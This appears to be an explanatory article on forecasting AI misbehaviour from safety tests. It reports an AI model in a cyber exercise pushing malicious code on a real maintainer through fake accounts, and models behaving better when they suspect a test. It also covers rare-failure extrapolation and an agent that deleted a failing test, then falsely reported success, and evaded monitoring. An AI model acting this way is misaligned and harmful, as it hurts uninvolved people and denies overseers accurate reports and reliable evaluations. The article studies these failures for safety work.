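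Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

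Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves and becomes more consistent in absolute terms. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.04 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 25% to 60%.

High incoherence also doesn't rule out a harmful goal. GPT-4o with the fish recipes gave misaligned answers to the fishing-trip message 8.7% of the time. If we score a misaligned answer as 1 and any other as 0, bias² is 0.087² = 0.008 and variance is 0.087 × 0.913 = 0.079, so incoherence is 91%. Those answers may all come from one malicious persona that the model occasionally adopts. To tell this apart from random error, someone would have to read the misaligned answers and see whether they have anything in common.

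Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and believe that the training rewards matched what people wanted on those tasks. Where the reward is wrong, they expect that as models improve, most errors will come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal, because training removes the other sources of error but not that one. Their results therefore don't apply directly to the coin experiment, where the intended goal and another goal earned the same reward, or to reward hacking, where the wrong goal earned more.

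## Safety tests of frontier models

Developers and governments test new AI models to predict how they will behave in real use. These predictions assume that a model will respond to real tasks as it does to test tasks. But current models often detect signs of a test, and these signs could change their behaviour much as the Python cue did in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore not behave well when those signs are absent.

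### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked several models to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. To see what the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

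In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The model had described the people it targeted as simulated, but the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing a summary the model had written of its own work just before it submitted the code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, and then made as many as 16 further corrections. One stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and another that the attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue in a simulation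 with no internet access or asked it about the situation.

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 corrections, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing one.

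### What the model's answers could predict

The model carried on every time after it received the corrections, so a forecaster who relied on its answers would have wrongly expected it to stop. The corrections changed its answers but not its actions, while a direct order changed its actions in most runs. During the task, its behaviour apparently depended more on its orders than on who would get hurt.

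One possible reason is that a direct question makes the model consider whether the attack is harmful, while nothing in the task prompts it to do so. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any reasoning about real-world harm. The researchers suggest that training on good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of the training.

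In the main comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A single question may therefore mislead a forecaster about what a model recognises.

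When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the attack, it also answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this change. Another model judged what Mythos 5 had seen and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one run.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many real programmers use. All the reasons that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported this conclusion, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same problem in this and other incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. If someone had questioned the model late in the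 attack, its answers might have matched its behaviour, but only because they had changed to fit it.

The replay doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack, because it began from the worst of the original runs, with the attack already under way and still listed among the next steps in the summary. The nine runs out of 43 (21%) are a better guide to how the model behaves from a fresh start, although they include less serious actions.

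### One test as a forecast of another

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out how common the behaviour is. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

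| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
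| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but we should expect them to behave differently in other situations. If GPT-5.5 stops mainly because it can't find a way to continue, an easier target or a more capable successor could lead to attacks. Opus 5.5's reasoning gives no similar reason to expect attacks. The replay supports this distinction, because GPT-5.5 often continued an attack already under way and Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5.1 also often continued attacks in the replay despite its score of 0.3%, so reasoning about harm in one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

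AISI had recognised this problem before the incident. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. It warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

### Two kinds of suspicion

A model can suspect that its surroundings are simulated, or that someone is testing whether it behaves well. The first suspicion could make it attack more than it would in reality, and the second could make it attack less.

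GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might be too high as a forecast for real systems. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, so its high attack rate is hard to dismiss as a reaction to the test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time, but the question itself may have prompted the idea.

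A model's belief that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after the exercise's instructions wrongly told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the test as a simulation in its reasoning.

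The later Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their results can't settle the question.

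### Has Mythos 5.2 improved?

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

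Training may have given Mythos 5.2 better dispositions, so that it would respect the limits of the sandbox anywhere. It may instead behave well only when it suspects a test, or both explanations may be partly true. The rate in a test is

test rate = q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₂

where q is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is how often it breaks the limits in those scenarios, and r₂ is how often it does so in the rest. Suppose that q is 96% in the sandbox test and 1% in similar situations in ordinary use. The following values of r₁ and r₂ are invented, but each pair reproduces the reported 3.1%.

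| Explanation | r₁, suspects a test | r₂, does not | Rate in the test | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better dispositions | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Depends on suspicion | 1.6% | 39% | 3.1% | 38.6% |
| Both | 2.8% | 10% | 3.1% | 9.9% |

In the second row, the model behaves exactly like Mythos 5 whenever it doesn't suspect a test. Its test score would be the same as if it had improved everywhere, but the forecast for ordinary use would be more than twelve times as high. The calculation shows that the two published figures rule out little. It doesn't show that the second row is true, because the 96% comes from a different test and a model that considers a possibility may not act on it.

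*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The two models still did about equally well in the sandbox, which slightly favours better dispositions over suspicion as the explanation. However, the audit covered other situations, so Opus 5.5 may have been just as suspicious as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

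The most direct way to find out whether signs of testing affect a model's behaviour is to change only those signs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's release announcement describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

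The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had become more honest everywhere, the line should have made little difference. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which could mean that it had improved or that it already suspected a test. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

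peralice calls these results tentative, and chose the added line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier work. The line may also work as a reminder to behave well rather than as a sign of a test. To check, researchers could add a line stating that the benchmark measures only speed, and in other runs a line stating that the company reviews how agents behave with real customers. If suspicion of a test is what matters, the first line should reduce cheating too. If the model responds to any mention of its behaviour, only the second should.

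To test whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test, researchers could suppress the internal activity associated with suspicion (an ablation) and check whether bad behaviour becomes more common. They would need to show that the change affects only suspicion and doesn't otherwise disrupt the model. Comparing runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't is easier but less informative, because the most suspicious-looking scenarios may also be the most tempting, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. The comparison group may also be small. If a model voiced suspicion in 96% of 300 runs, only about 12 runs would be left without it.

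### Extrapolating rare behaviours

Even when a model does not suspect that it is being tested, a test with too few runs can miss a behaviour. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater than this because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios. A model in wide use may handle millions of tasks, so even a much lower rate would produce many failures.

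In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to forecast failures that don't occur in the test. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that produces a safe answer once may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every query in the test and look at how fast it rises among the riskiest ones.

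Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−log Q(n) = A · n^(−k)

where A and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

In this invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −2. The forecast assumes that the logarithm keeps halving each time the queries become ten times as rare.

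| How rare the query is | log₁₀ Q | Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 0.10 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 0.32 | Forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries only once, the chance of seeing the behaviour would have been about 2%. But on the same curve, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 100,000 queries is more than 99%.

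Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of using only the riskiest.

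The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast will be one of these larger misses. Some of this error is unavoidable because the riskiest query in a sample depends partly on chance.

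The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in two-option questions. They varied the system prompt, which gives a model its role and standing instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The simpler method's error in those cases was 0.18.

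These forecasts all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models. They also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude.

For a network with several strategies, the method also requires that no new strategy controls its behavior on rarer queries. Suppose one deployed query in 20,000 contains a cue that gives the model a 25% chance of misbehaving, and all other queries are practically safe. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 5% chance of including the cue. If the cue is missing, the ten riskiest queries reflect only the safe strategy, so the curve will forecast almost no risk. But about five of 100,000 deployed queries should contain the cue, and the chance of at least one failure is about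 70%.

Signs that a model is being tested can break the same assumption. If every test query contains these signs and deployment queries don't, a larger test will forecast more precisely how the model behaves when the signs are present, but it won't help forecast how the model behaves in deployment.

### Evaluations built from real usage

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, because people wrote the requests for their own purposes. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then reported that it had updated all the tests.

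With 8,600 sessions, the sampling error on a 2% rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way. Forecasting from that rate adds larger uncertainties. Other companies' programmers may ask for different work, and the next version of a model may behave differently, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did when the added line mentioned the benchmark. The rate also depends on how well the reviewing system recognises misbehaviour.

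When Anthropic first searched for incidents like AISI's, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in one of the four cases, Anthropic's usual monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

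Developers can also use real records to test a new model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of simulations of its internal coding traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour. They also cite its finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, far less often than GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's scenarios. A simulation based on such traffic starts with realistic requests, but it still has to invent the results of any new action the model takes. If those results look fabricated, the model may suspect that it is in a simulation.
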